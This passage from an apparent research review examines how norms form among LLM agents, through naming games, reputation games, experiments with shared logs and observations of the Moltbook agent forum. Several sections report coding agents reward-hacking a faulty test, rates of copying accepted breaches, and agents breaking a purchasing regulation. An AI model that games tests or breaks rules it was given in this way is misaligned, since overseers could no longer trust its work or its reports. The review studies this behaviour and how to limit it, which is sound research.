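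The bias in the Llama groups is already present in how a single agent responds to its memories, and interaction reveals it by giving agents the memories that trigger it. When a Llama 3.1 agent has failed to match its partner twice, first choosing M when the partner chose Q and then Q when the partner chose M, it chooses M next 85% of the time. If the letters are swapped, it chooses Q only 45% of the time. An experimenter could therefore find the bias by giving one agent an invented memory. A similar bias appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

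### What a committed minority can change

The committed agents' influence shows that the other agents respond to what happens in the group, because an agent that only repeated a preference from training would ignore them. Earlier theoretical work had put the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention at 10% to 40% of the group, and an experiment with people had supported a figure of 25%. Among the language models, the share ranged from zero to 67%. Llama 3.1 groups that began with full agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

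The number of agents needed to change a group's convention depends heavily on the direction of the change. One agent in 48 could move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, but moving it from M to Q took six. The Llama 3 groups were larger and their agents remembered only three encounters, so their thresholds are not strictly comparable with the others. If norms about conduct behave similarly, a few persistent agents could move a group towards a norm its model already tends to adopt, but moving it the other way would take many more.

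### Recall and disposition

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that agents may converge because their training data included research on how such games are played. They showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge.

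Barrie and Törnberg also point out that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the matching word after a success, which makes repetition trivial. This probably matters little, because Llama 3.1 agents that could choose either letter repeated a successful first choice 99.4% of the time.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that knowing the game would not produce the result. When they asked the models whether they faced one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. The best strategy with a single partner is to repeat the first successful choice. But if every pair in a population did this, different pairs would keep different words and the group would never converge. A model reproducing the textbook solution also would not abandon an established convention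 because of a few committed agents.

This reply is convincing about recall, but a norm can also come from dispositions a model acquired in training. Llama 3.1's preference for M came from training and decided the outcome in all 40 groups, though it isn't in any textbook. Asking a model what it knows about a game won't uncover such dispositions.

Dispositions probably matter more in large groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can amplify a model's bias, introduce a new one or reverse an existing one, and that the outcome becomes predictable above a critical group size. According to Anagnou and Salge, this size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. A few chance early matches can decide which word wins in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so every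 large group that reaches agreement chooses the same word. If this also holds for norms of conduct, experiments with nine or twelve agents may exaggerate how much a group's history would matter on a platform with thousands.

### Learners that have never read anything

Lin and colleagues studied a learner that, unlike language models, was not trained on descriptions of reputation and gossip. It plays a donation game in which the recipient rates each gift from 0 to 1, and nobody tells the learner which end of the scale is good.

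In the hardest setting, the learner plays with two other agents. One never gives. The other gives more when its own reputation and its partner's are high, so the learner does best by giving to this agent and rating it well. From public observations, the learner builds a model of how each agent gives and rates. It then calculates how a small change in its own giving or rating would affect the other agents' ratings, their later gifts and eventually its own payoff. This calculation is the reciprocity gradient of the paper's title. By following it, the learner earned 99% of what it would have earned under full cooperation. Learners using standard methods, which estimate the value of an action from sampled results, ended up giving almost nothing to anyone.

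The experiment shows that an agent can learn the value of a good reputation without any human text. But the other agents followed fixed rules, so the learner adapted to an existing norm instead of helping to form one. Groups that start without a norm seem to do much worse. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Anastassacos and others, in which learners with public reputation labels could not start cooperating unless the experimenters added agents with fixed strategies or an extra reward. Language models may be able to start cooperating without such help because training has already given them expectations about one another.

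Another result suggests that the agents also start out with a habit of honest reporting. When no pair of agents met twice, Lin and colleagues' learner earned only 79% of the full-cooperation payoff. It still chose carefully whom to give to, but it rated everyone the same because accurate ratings no longer raised its payoff. ALIGN's recipients had equally little to gain from accurate ratings, yet they praised most gifts and usually criticised a planted defector. Self-interest does not explain this habit, so it must have come from their training or their prompts.

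### Imported norms and group norms

The case that agents import their norms from training is strongest where they agree before they have interacted. When questioned alone, most models condemn refusing to help a good person, and agents that run on the same model will agree on much more. Models also learn how reputation works from their training data, which ranges from everyday stories about gossip to game theory textbooks. Anagnou and Salge call the result an *emulated regularity*, a pattern that human communities once maintained through praise and blame and that agents reproduce even though no agent has praised or blamed another for it.

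Models also seem to start out with some sensitivity to being judged. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in a simulated meeting on a question with no correct answer, after hearing their peers argue for the other side. Five of the six models gave in more often when others could react to their vote, for instance because their name was on the ballot or they would keep working with the same colleagues.

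Training cannot explain why groups of identical agents develop different norms, as ALIGN's Qwen3 groups did. In the naming game, some of Claude's groups settled on Q and others on M. The experiments with committed agents are better evidence that history matters, because the experimenters deliberately changed the group's history and the convention changed as a result.

These two cases are compatible because they explain different things. A group's history can determine whether cooperation takes hold even if every agent already knew what cooperation was and approved of it. ALIGN's runs show a choice between two familiar patterns, giving and refusing. They don't show agents coming to disapprove of something they had no opinion about before, which would be much better evidence that the group itself had formed the norm.

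### A test with invented acts

Current models struggle with unfamiliar norms even when the group already has one. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a model as a newcomer in a simulated setting, such as a café or shop, where everyone must follow a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as walking only in one direction. A red X marks anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps of practice, the newcomer has to complete a task without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44%. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the rule, its success rate rose to 91%, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule.

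The models learned mostly from their own penalties, less from other agents' penalties, and hardly at all from watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once wrongly believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this rule 173 times without a penalty, but changed its mind only after receiving a penalty itself. This is a bad sign for a shared log, which is useful mainly because agents can learn from what happened to others. But agents may learn more from a written complaint than from a red X, because a complaint can state the rule.

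Agents may also mistake a habit for a norm. *Reading the Room* (2026) tested agents in communities that enforced a rule, such as including a smiley face in every message, while a member had an unrelated habit, such as writing in lower case. Agents sometimes described the rule correctly but still failed to separate it from such habits in practice. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar check by Li and colleagues. It never mistook an irrelevant behaviour for the rule, although the distraction lowered its success on two of eight norms.

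All the agents in NormGym except the newcomer follow a script, so it can only test whether the newcomer learns a norm. To test whether a group can form one, an experimenter could change the donation game so that donors have two ways to give, called "brelling" and "tarning". Either would take 1 point from the donor and give the recipient 5, and donors could still refuse to give. Agents would publish messages in a shared log, as in ALIGN, but the prompt wouldn't mention norms or say that either way of giving is better.

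The experimenter would first look for hidden preferences by giving single agents many different invented histories and asking them to choose and judge after each one. The naming game shows that testing agents with an empty memory is not enough. Swapping the two words in half of the groups would reveal any remaining preference for the sound of one word.

Suppose 20 groups then play the game. Agents in each group may come to condemn one way of giving and refuse those who use it. If every group condemns tarning, the cause is almost certainly in the model, since chance alone would make all 20 groups condemn the same way of giving only about once in 500,000 tries. If some groups condemn tarning and the rest condemn brelling, the standard must have come from the groups' histories. If no group comes to care about the difference, the norms in other simulations probably depend on meanings that agents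 bring with them.

The experimenter could test the role of history by writing the first complaint in each log and choosing at random what it condemns. If groups tend to condemn whatever the first complaint condemned, the log caused the norm. Giving a newcomer the log of a group that condemns tarning, or of one that condemns brelling, would then show whether the log alone is enough to pass the norm on. Repeating the first test with much larger groups would show whether the first complaint still matters.

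Even a clear result would show only where the content of the norm came from. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the labels would stop a model from recognising a game's general structure, and an agent whose training text never mentioned tarning has still learned that groups have rules and that people complain when someone breaks them. To test whether agents could develop the practice of judging one another, an experimenter would need a whole group of learners like Lin and colleagues', trained without human text and with no established rules to adapt to.

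## Experiments with a shared record of accepted and rejected work

Most of the simulations compared groups with a log to groups without one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, changed single lines of a shared record and counted how many of the coding agents that read it then broke a rule by reward hacking, which means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

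Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models, with 20,111 agents (counting each agent once for every round it worked). Four fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the figures below are for that model unless otherwise noted.

### A test that honest code cannot pass

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An agent could obey by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the test. It broke the rule if it made the faulty test pass.

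In the team experiments, agents could also open a file showing the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most of these experiments, an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed every visible test and "rejected" if it did not. On these problems, the check rejected all the honest work and accepted only breaches, so agents saw the opposite standard in the log from the one in their instructions.

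When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% broke it in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The rule was broken by 30 of 68 single agents who were given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not.

Once the record showed an accepted breach by a teammate, 94% of the agents who saw it broke the rule, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This difference probably overstates the effect, because the first breaches came from live teammates and agents were not randomly assigned to see them. A problem that tempted one agent was likely to tempt the rest of its team. Later experiments avoided this by planting the record, and the effect was still very large. One accepted breach raised rule-breaking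 from 44% to 96%. The share rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

### What others did and what the system approved

Readers learn from an accepted breach both what a teammate did (a descriptive signal) and that the system approved it (an injunctive signal). Vaid separated the two signals by removing the labels, the sentence about acceptance, or both. The table gives the results of three experiments.

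| What the agents saw | Broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Empty record, nothing about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Empty record, sentence about acceptance | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A breach, no label and no sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A breach labelled accepted, no sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| A breach without a label, sentence about acceptance | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| A breach labelled accepted, sentence about acceptance | 81 of 84 (96%) |

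Either signal alone greatly increased rule-breaking. Approval without an example raised it from 6% to 44%, and an example without approval raised it to 64%. The rows come from separate experiments, and the agents in the second row worked alone, so small differences between rows mean little.

In one experiment, the record showed an accepted breach, followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the offender. Adding this line reduced rule-breaking from 96% to 68%, about the same rate as when the record showed a breach with no approval attached. The audit seems to have cancelled the effect of the approval but not the effect of seeing the breach.

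Vaid had an AI agent read the code of each submission and accept or reject it. This reviewer did better, approving only 1 of 172 breaches. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a breach in the record (34%) broke the rule themselves. That rate is far below those for accepted breaches but well above the 6% for an empty record.

### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, or they may learn from the record a method that works where every honest attempt fails.

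The sentence about acceptance taught agents nothing about how to break the rule, yet 44% of them broke it, which is good evidence that they took acceptance as permission. Agents also copied a breach more often when the record attributed it to a teammate (84 of 84) than when it attributed the same code to their own earlier attempt (72 of 84). Some wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Vaid gives such statements less weight than the label experiments.

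Vaid also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to look for signs of permission in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means being told that cheating is allowed, an accepted breach scored 0.49 and the same breach without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap heavily, so this result adds little evidence.

Agents copied even breaches that the record condemned, which permission cannot explain. They may have been learning a method, because a rejected breach still shows code that gets past the faulty test. The number of examples also mattered less than expected if agents were judging how common the practice was. Most of the effect came from the first accepted breach. Going from one to three raised rule-breaking from 96% to 100%, from 86% to 94% for GPT-4.1, and from 58% to 68% for Terra.

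A natural test is to tell agents about a breach without showing them the code. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) came close in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* They gave coding tasks with a faulty test like Vaid's to 420 teams of three agents, across seven models. A scripted teammate then posted one message in the team chat or stayed silent. In some teams it admitted to cheating and added that "everyone does it". In others it said it had left the bad test failing and explained why.

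With a silent teammate, 62.9% of agents cheated. The confession raised this to 66.2%, or about 14 more agents out of 420, and the honest message lowered it to 55.7%, about 30 fewer. The confession briefly named the trick, so the comparison with Vaid is imperfect. Ozer and colleagues also had less chance of finding an effect, because peers influenced only the models that did not already cheat almost always or almost never. Their instructions, unlike Vaid's, forbade editing the tests but not every other way of cheating, and told agents that they had already failed three times.

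The confession changed what agents said more than what they did. After hearing it, 13.7% of the agents that cheated claimed that cheating was normal, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. They often presented it as the team's norm, repeating as fact a claim from one message. If they had been writing in a shared log, the next reader would have found several agents affirming a norm that came only from a scripted message.

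Peer approval also had little effect in Vaid's experiments. When the offender recommended the breach in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. Agents were influenced by approval from the system that decided whether work counted. ALIGN's agents had no such system and could only learn from each other what the group approved of, so Vaid's results for labels may not apply to peer verdicts in a log like ALIGN's.

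### When a recorded penalty deters

Purchasing agents responded differently to punishment. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to choose a company's printer toner supplier. An environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, but the cheapest of these charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt mentioned a small and unlikely fine, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 12%. News that a peer had been fined raised these rates to 92% and 80%.

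News of a peer that had escaped an audit had less effect. It significantly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models, by 41 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok. Okamoto and colleagues read this as a sign that some models treat a peer's violation as a descriptive norm. The two models could equally have calculated that they were less likely to be caught, since the news also suggests that audits miss violations. Each rate is based on 15 to 25 answers, so only the large differences are reliable.

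A penalty worked here, whereas 68% of agents still broke the rule with the audit in Vaid's record. One likely reason is that buying from the cheaper supplier takes no skill. Agents learned from the report of a fine what a breach costs, but not how to commit one, whereas Vaid's audit line appeared directly below working code that showed them how. The fine also made a breach less profitable for the company, and agents in Vaid's experiments faced no comparable penalty. A cleaner test would announce a penalty for a coding breach and leave out the code.

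A recorded penalty can also backfire if it is small. When the regulation only required certified suppliers, Gemini complied every time. It complied 34% of the time when the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and every time when the fine was large and likely. The small fine equalled the saving from breaking the rule and would seldom be due, so Gemini may have treated it as the price of doing so. Agents that read a log full of light penalties could similarly conclude that they have little to lose by breaking the rules.

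### Where the breach did not spread

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted breach. A developer's small test suggests that two other Claude models behave similarly. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a small program 200 times, and no run broke the rule. In 80 of those runs, the code still contained an old breach with a note saying it had been approved. None of the 80 removed the breach, so it remained as a precedent for later readers.

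However, models from the same family can differ widely in how often they copy cheating. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models until they cheated on coding tests, then showed their work to other models. When shown ten examples from the more influential of two such small models, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheating in 85% of submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. GPT-5.5's low rate was not simply refusal, since it cheated in about a quarter of cases after its first attempt failed and it received the error report. Hu and colleagues warn that a low rate of copying can mean that a model did not recognise the trick or could not carry it out.

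The difficulty of honest work matters too. In Hu and colleagues' model, each agent sees *k* examples of work that passed. Let *θ* be the chance that it copies a breach when exactly one of the examples is a breach, and *u* its chance of passing when none is. While breaches are rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing work by about

*R* = *kθ* / *u*.

With five examples and *θ* = 0.1, breaches die out if agents can solve 80% of tasks honestly (*R* = 0.63) and spread if they can solve only 30% (*R* = 1.67). Honest successes reduce the share of breaches in the record. In Vaid's tasks no honest submission could pass, so 94% is probably close to the worst case. Hu and colleagues found direct support for the effect of honest successes when an agent combined the work of four others. It often kept a breach if no honest candidate had passed, but almost never if one had.

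Vaid's evidence that the habit carries over to new tasks is mixed. Agents who had seen an accepted breach on one problem broke the rule on the next 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A norm should persist when a group's members change, but this habit mostly did not. A log may transmit it better than private notes. Hu and colleagues let agents consult a shared memory of earlier submissions and their results, and several models then copied breaches on new tasks, most often Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7.

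Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent broke the rule in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents breaking the rule on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with at least one rule-breaking neighbour broke the rule 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time.

The planted agent had only six neighbours, so at most 3% of the live agents in each network could have seen its first breach. Most of the 11% who broke the rule in that round must have had another reason. Vaid found in a separate experiment that unexplained failures by honest teammates can also lead agents to break the rule. In that experiment, 14% of agents broke it after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did after seeing an empty record.

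On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents broke the rule, so a planted breach failed to spread at all in some networks, and the 44% comes from a single programming problem. Each agent worked on only one problem, so the comparison did not test whether a habit persisted. More broadly, Vaid acknowledges that the findings are limited because most experiments began with a planted breach and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

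### Warnings from honest agents

An honest agent could limit rule-breaking by posting a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. In the networks, rule-breaking was 12% after three rounds with such warnings, compared with 30% without them. In teams of six with one offender, 61 of 80 agents broke the rule when nobody objected, 12 did so after one warning, and 2 did so after a second.

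After a warning, agents were much more likely to copy a breach that the record had already accepted (82%) than one with no label (20%). A note that an honest agent placed above its own code in the record had almost no effect: 78 of 84 agents still broke the rule, compared with 81 without it. The record also contained an accepted breach, so it is unclear how much of the note's failure was due to its being in the record rather than the chat.

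Injunctive norms may not explain the warnings' whole effect, because the warnings also told agents that the test was faulty, which gave them an honest explanation for failing it. In another experiment, Vaid added only a note that the test was faulty, with no disapproval of anyone. Copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% for Terra, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna. The honest teammate in Ozer and colleagues' study condemned nobody either. Some of what looks like obedience to a group's disapproval may be agents taking a legitimate way out, but none of these experiments tested this by posting disapproval alone.

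### Ten reports or one

If two warnings in a log have more effect than one, readers need to know whether the second agent checked the test or merely repeated the first warning, because only a check adds evidence. The same applies to complaints about an agent's conduct.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports two tests of how Claude models weigh what others tell them. In the first, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted accurate reports. Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In the second, groups of four chose between two options. The facts known to all four members favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were each known to only one member. Mythos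 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right.

Anthropic concludes that every model tested understands in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but that the models are not disposed to act on this without prompting. Neither test varied how often a claim was repeated, so the groups may have failed because members gave the shared facts too much weight or because they did not disclose their own.

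*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave model judges claims about invented people, supported by one to ten identical reports from different outlets. Some judges accepted more falsehoods as the number of copies grew, even when a note said the reports were all reprints of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account and sometimes declined to decide.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exactly how much repeated reports should count when each is right 65% of the time. Suppose three entries in a log accuse B of refusing without cause, and a reader starts out undecided. The reader should be 86% sure of the accusation if the entries are independent, but only 65% sure, the same as for a single entry, if they are copies of one another. If the entries share a source but each adds some observation of its own, with a correlation of 0.3 between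 their errors, they are worth 1.7 independent entries and the reader should be about 74% sure.

Telling agents to count each source once is therefore too crude. When reports from the same source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction exactly and went from almost perfect answers to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in that case, but it improved when the reports were copies.

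If a log omits where each claim came from, readers can't tell copied support from independent support. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) argues that no rule based only on the reports can make that distinction. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents reading one shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or through a judge who could see the original material. The paper suggests recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. In a reputation log, each entry would have to show whether its writer witnessed the act or read about it, which matters more where one operator can post under many names.

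### Condemning an act without displaying it

An entry that condemns an act also shows it to readers, and the example can influence them more than the condemnation does. The risk depends on what they learn from the entry. When C complains that B refused to give, D learns nothing about how to refuse, and at most that refusals happen in this group. But when rejected code contains a working trick, everyone who opens the file can learn it.

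Vaid's record was both a history of conduct and a library of reusable work, but a log could keep the two separate. To judge an agent, readers need to know what it did, to whom and why, but they rarely need a working copy of the breach. A log could publish the verdict, the rule and the honest alternative, and leave the offending work with an auditor. Readers who cannot inspect the evidence would then have to trust whoever wrote the verdict, and false accusations would be harder to expose. Nobody has shown that this design would work, and Vaid lists removing rejected breaches from the record as a question for future research.

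Vaid's other proposals follow more directly from the results. Vaid proposes that a system label work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, because a mistaken approval is hard to take back, and that warnings reach the team before that label does. Hu and colleagues tested reviewers as a filter. The reviewers blocked most breaches but also rejected some genuine solutions, and most of them let more breaches through when they could see that the code had passed the visible tests.

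Better entries may not be enough if agents take too little notice of what happens to others. Newcomers in NormGym learned mainly from their own penalties, and further training by Li and colleagues did little to help models learn from other agents' behaviour.

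## Observations of agents on public platforms

In the experiments so far, a researcher chose the agents, set the task and often planted the first entry in the record. On a public platform, many people set up agents for their own purposes, so any norm that appears there was not built into an experiment. But researchers can only watch these agents. They cannot rewrite the record to see whether the agents' behavior changes, which is the best test of whether a habit is a norm.

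### Moltbook and karma

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 27 January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that people may read it but not take part. Agents write posts in topic-based communities, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. The feed can rank posts by their votes. Each agent has a public score called karma, which adds up the votes on everything it has written. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that turns a language model into a personal assistant with a lasting memory, and also do other work for their owners.

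Karma reflects what an agent writes, whereas reputations in the donation game reflect how an agent treats others. Karma also records almost nothing but approval. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found that only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes on posts were downvotes. An agent whose posts everyone dislikes therefore has much the same karma as one whose posts nobody noticed, and agents mostly have to express disapproval in writing.

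Moltbook grew quickly and then lost most of its active members. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2.8 million registered agents within three weeks. But De Marzo and colleagues found that only about 185,000 had posted or commented by 6 October. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. In early October, agents were still writing about 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few dozen new agents were joining in each day.

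### Recurring patterns within communities

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for norms in the site's first month, using data on about a million posts and 148,000 agents. They asked whether posts within a community follow recurring patterns and whether members object when someone breaks one.

The analysis covered the 189 communities with at least 100 posts. Software grouped posts with similar content into clusters, and a language model read the ten most typical posts in each cluster to judge whether they followed a format peculiar to that community, such as a required opening tag or a fixed order of fields. The model identified such a format in 406 of 861 clusters, and 130 of the 189 communities (69%) had at least one of these clusters.

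Feng and colleagues checked these judgements against posts for trading "mbc-20" tokens, a cryptocurrency scheme native to Moltbook. Every such post contains a line of code that a text search can find. Nearly all the posts in clusters that the model had described as token posts contained the line, and almost none in the other clusters did. The model can therefore recognise an obvious template, but the check does not show that it was right about subtler formats, which nobody had labelled independently.

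The test also lacks a baseline, such as how often the model would detect a format in clusters of posts drawn at random from the whole site. The ten posts nearest the centre of a cluster are bound to be alike, and the procedure does not require them to come from different agents. A community could therefore pass because one agent posts a daily bulletin in the same layout. Even a format that many agents share is only a convention unless they disapprove of departures from it.

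### Objections to an intrusion

On 9 February, token posts flooded the site. Feng and colleagues count 356,389 of them, or 96% of everything posted that day. (Chen and colleagues, who took their first snapshot that day, have only 57,113 posts of any kind for that date.) To test whether agents objected, Feng and colleagues excluded 29 communities whose descriptions mention cryptocurrency or tokens, which left 160 where such posts were out of place. They searched these for posts that discussed the tokens in ordinary language and found 886. About a third were complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam".

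| Communities not about tokens | Number | Discussed the token posts | Complained about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had received token posts | 47 | 30 | 21 |
| Had not received any | 113 | 60 | 30 |

Sixty communities discussed the token posts without having received any, and 30 of them complained about the posts. Feng and colleagues suggest that agents enforce norms across community boundaries. A simpler explanation is that an agent reading the site's general feed that day would have seen little except token posts, wherever it usually wrote. One complaint, "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", is about the writer's own inconvenience, not another community's rules.

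If we also count the communities that never mentioned the tokens, 45% of those that had received token posts complained, compared with 27% of the rest. We would expect this if members were defending their own community, but busy communities probably both attracted more token posts and had more members who might complain.

A larger problem is that Feng and colleagues do not connect the two tests. They do not report whether the communities that complained were the ones with a recognisable format, or whether anyone complained that a post broke it. The complaints show that agents disapprove of spam, but people have condemned spam on forums for decades and models are trained on what they wrote, so the agents may have learned this standard before they joined the platform.

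The site's operators also removed most of the spam. Chen and colleagues compared snapshots from 9 and 16 February and found that 57,093 posts had disappeared, 87% of which matched spam keywords. Complaints may have prompted the operators to act, but neither study examined this.

Chen and colleagues describe a more distinctive kind of disapproval, in which agents coined the term "LinkedIn Molty" to criticise generic, inauthentic posts. The name suggests that several agents recognise this kind of offence, although people mock LinkedIn posts too. Another widely shared post, which received 728 upvotes, argued that Moltbook rewards "reaction over truth, utility, or reliability".

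Manik and Wang (2026) found that posts urging other agents to take some action were more likely to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour, according to a summary by Feng and colleagues. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* that Manik and Wang found such language in 18.4% of posts.

These warnings are closer to enforcement than the complaints about tokens, because they are direct replies to the post at fault. But developers train models to warn about dangerous instructions, so an agent that had never read another agent's warning would probably give one anyway. To attribute the warnings to the group's influence, a study would have to show that agents warn more often, or about different things, after seeing others do so.

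### Many comments, few conversations

A group can learn from a rebuke only if the offender or other members read it, and agents on Moltbook seldom answer one another. Of the 1.55 million comments that Chen and colleagues analysed, 93% replied to a post and 7% to another comment. On Reddit, 30% to 50% of comments reply to other comments. In Feng and colleagues' data, only 2.9% of pairs commented on each other's writing.

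Agents do respond to each other, since a comment on a post addresses its author, but the author usually doesn't answer and a third agent rarely takes sides. Chen and colleagues may overstate the pattern in long discussions, because they could only collect the first 100 comments on each post, and early comments have less to reply to. De Marzo and colleagues found that 87% of discussions with at least 25 comments contained some replies to comments, although the longest chain typically had only three levels.

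Feng and colleagues found that most hostile comments received no reply, and take this as a sign of restraint. But most comments of any kind go unanswered, so agents may not have treated hostile ones differently. Hostile comments made up 13.7% of those under hostile posts, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Agents may have copied the tone they saw, as drivers in a study by Cialdini and colleagues littered more in a garage that was already littered. Or some subjects may provoke hostility in both posts and comments.

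Estimates of how concentrated the votes are differ widely. Li, Ma and colleagues cite Wang and others' finding that the top 10% of posts hold 96.64% of all upvotes. This implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.87, on a scale where 0 means every post has the same number of upvotes and 1 means a single post has them all. Chen and colleagues report values between 0.52 and 0.72, so the two studies must have used very different posts or vote counts.

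In Chen and colleagues' data, comments were more unequally distributed than votes. The Gini coefficient for comments was 0.89 in the first eleven days, compared with 0.64 to 0.74 in six Reddit communities. Automated flooding probably explains part of this inequality. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that nine accounts wrote 40% of all comments in their data, which ran up to 8 February. De Marzo and colleagues found that about half of the comments they had stored were on just 0.8% of posts, which spam bots had flooded.

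Moltbook still resembles human forums in several ways after the flooded posts are removed. A few posts attract most of the discussion, and the rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age. However, approval grows more slowly than discussion on Moltbook. A discussion ten times as long has only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out four explanations for this, including hidden downvotes and the author's standing, but have not found the cause.

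Resemblances between how agents behave on Moltbook and how people behave on Reddit are weak evidence of norms among the agents. The two sites have the same kind of feed and voting, and a feed that shows popular posts first will concentrate attention whether its readers are people or agents.

### Whether karma changed conduct

Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to votes. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% towards the middle of the karma ranking.

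This pattern could appear even if votes had no effect. Suppose an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its *n* posts. On average, (*n* − 1)/2 posts come after it, or a share of (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). That is 25% for an agent with two posts, 40% for one with five, and nearly 50% for one with hundreds. Agents with little karma tend to have few posts, so their share would be low anyway.

The 60% figure needs another explanation, because it means that agents' most popular posts tended to come early. The token flood might explain it, since it added hundreds of thousands of posts in the second week, and few of these are likely to have been any agent's most popular.

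Feng and colleagues also report that 71% of agents drifted away from their own profile descriptions after their most upvoted post. The average similarity between posts and profile fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But they also found that similarity declines over an agent's first week anyway, and token posts would lower it further. Without a comparison to agents that received no such reward, the study cannot show that votes caused the drift.

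To test whether agents learned from votes, Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and picked out the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts in each batch. If agents were learning, the content of the next batch should have moved towards the high-scoring posts and away from the low-scoring ones. On average it did neither, and the results were almost the same when the scores were shuffled at random. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it either.

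Their test would miss some kinds of learning, such as posting more often. The data also end less than two weeks after the launch, and posts received so few votes (2.4 upvotes on average in the first eleven days) that an agent's best and worst posts often had nearly the same score. Still, this is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and it suggests that karma in that period mostly reflected how agents behaved without changing it.

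One possible reason is that agents take their character from their owners. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites earlier work that found an agent's behaviour depends mainly on a file called SOUL.md, in which its owner describes its personality, and much less on social feedback. Some owners let their agents edit the file, so an agent could in principle record what it had learned from the votes.

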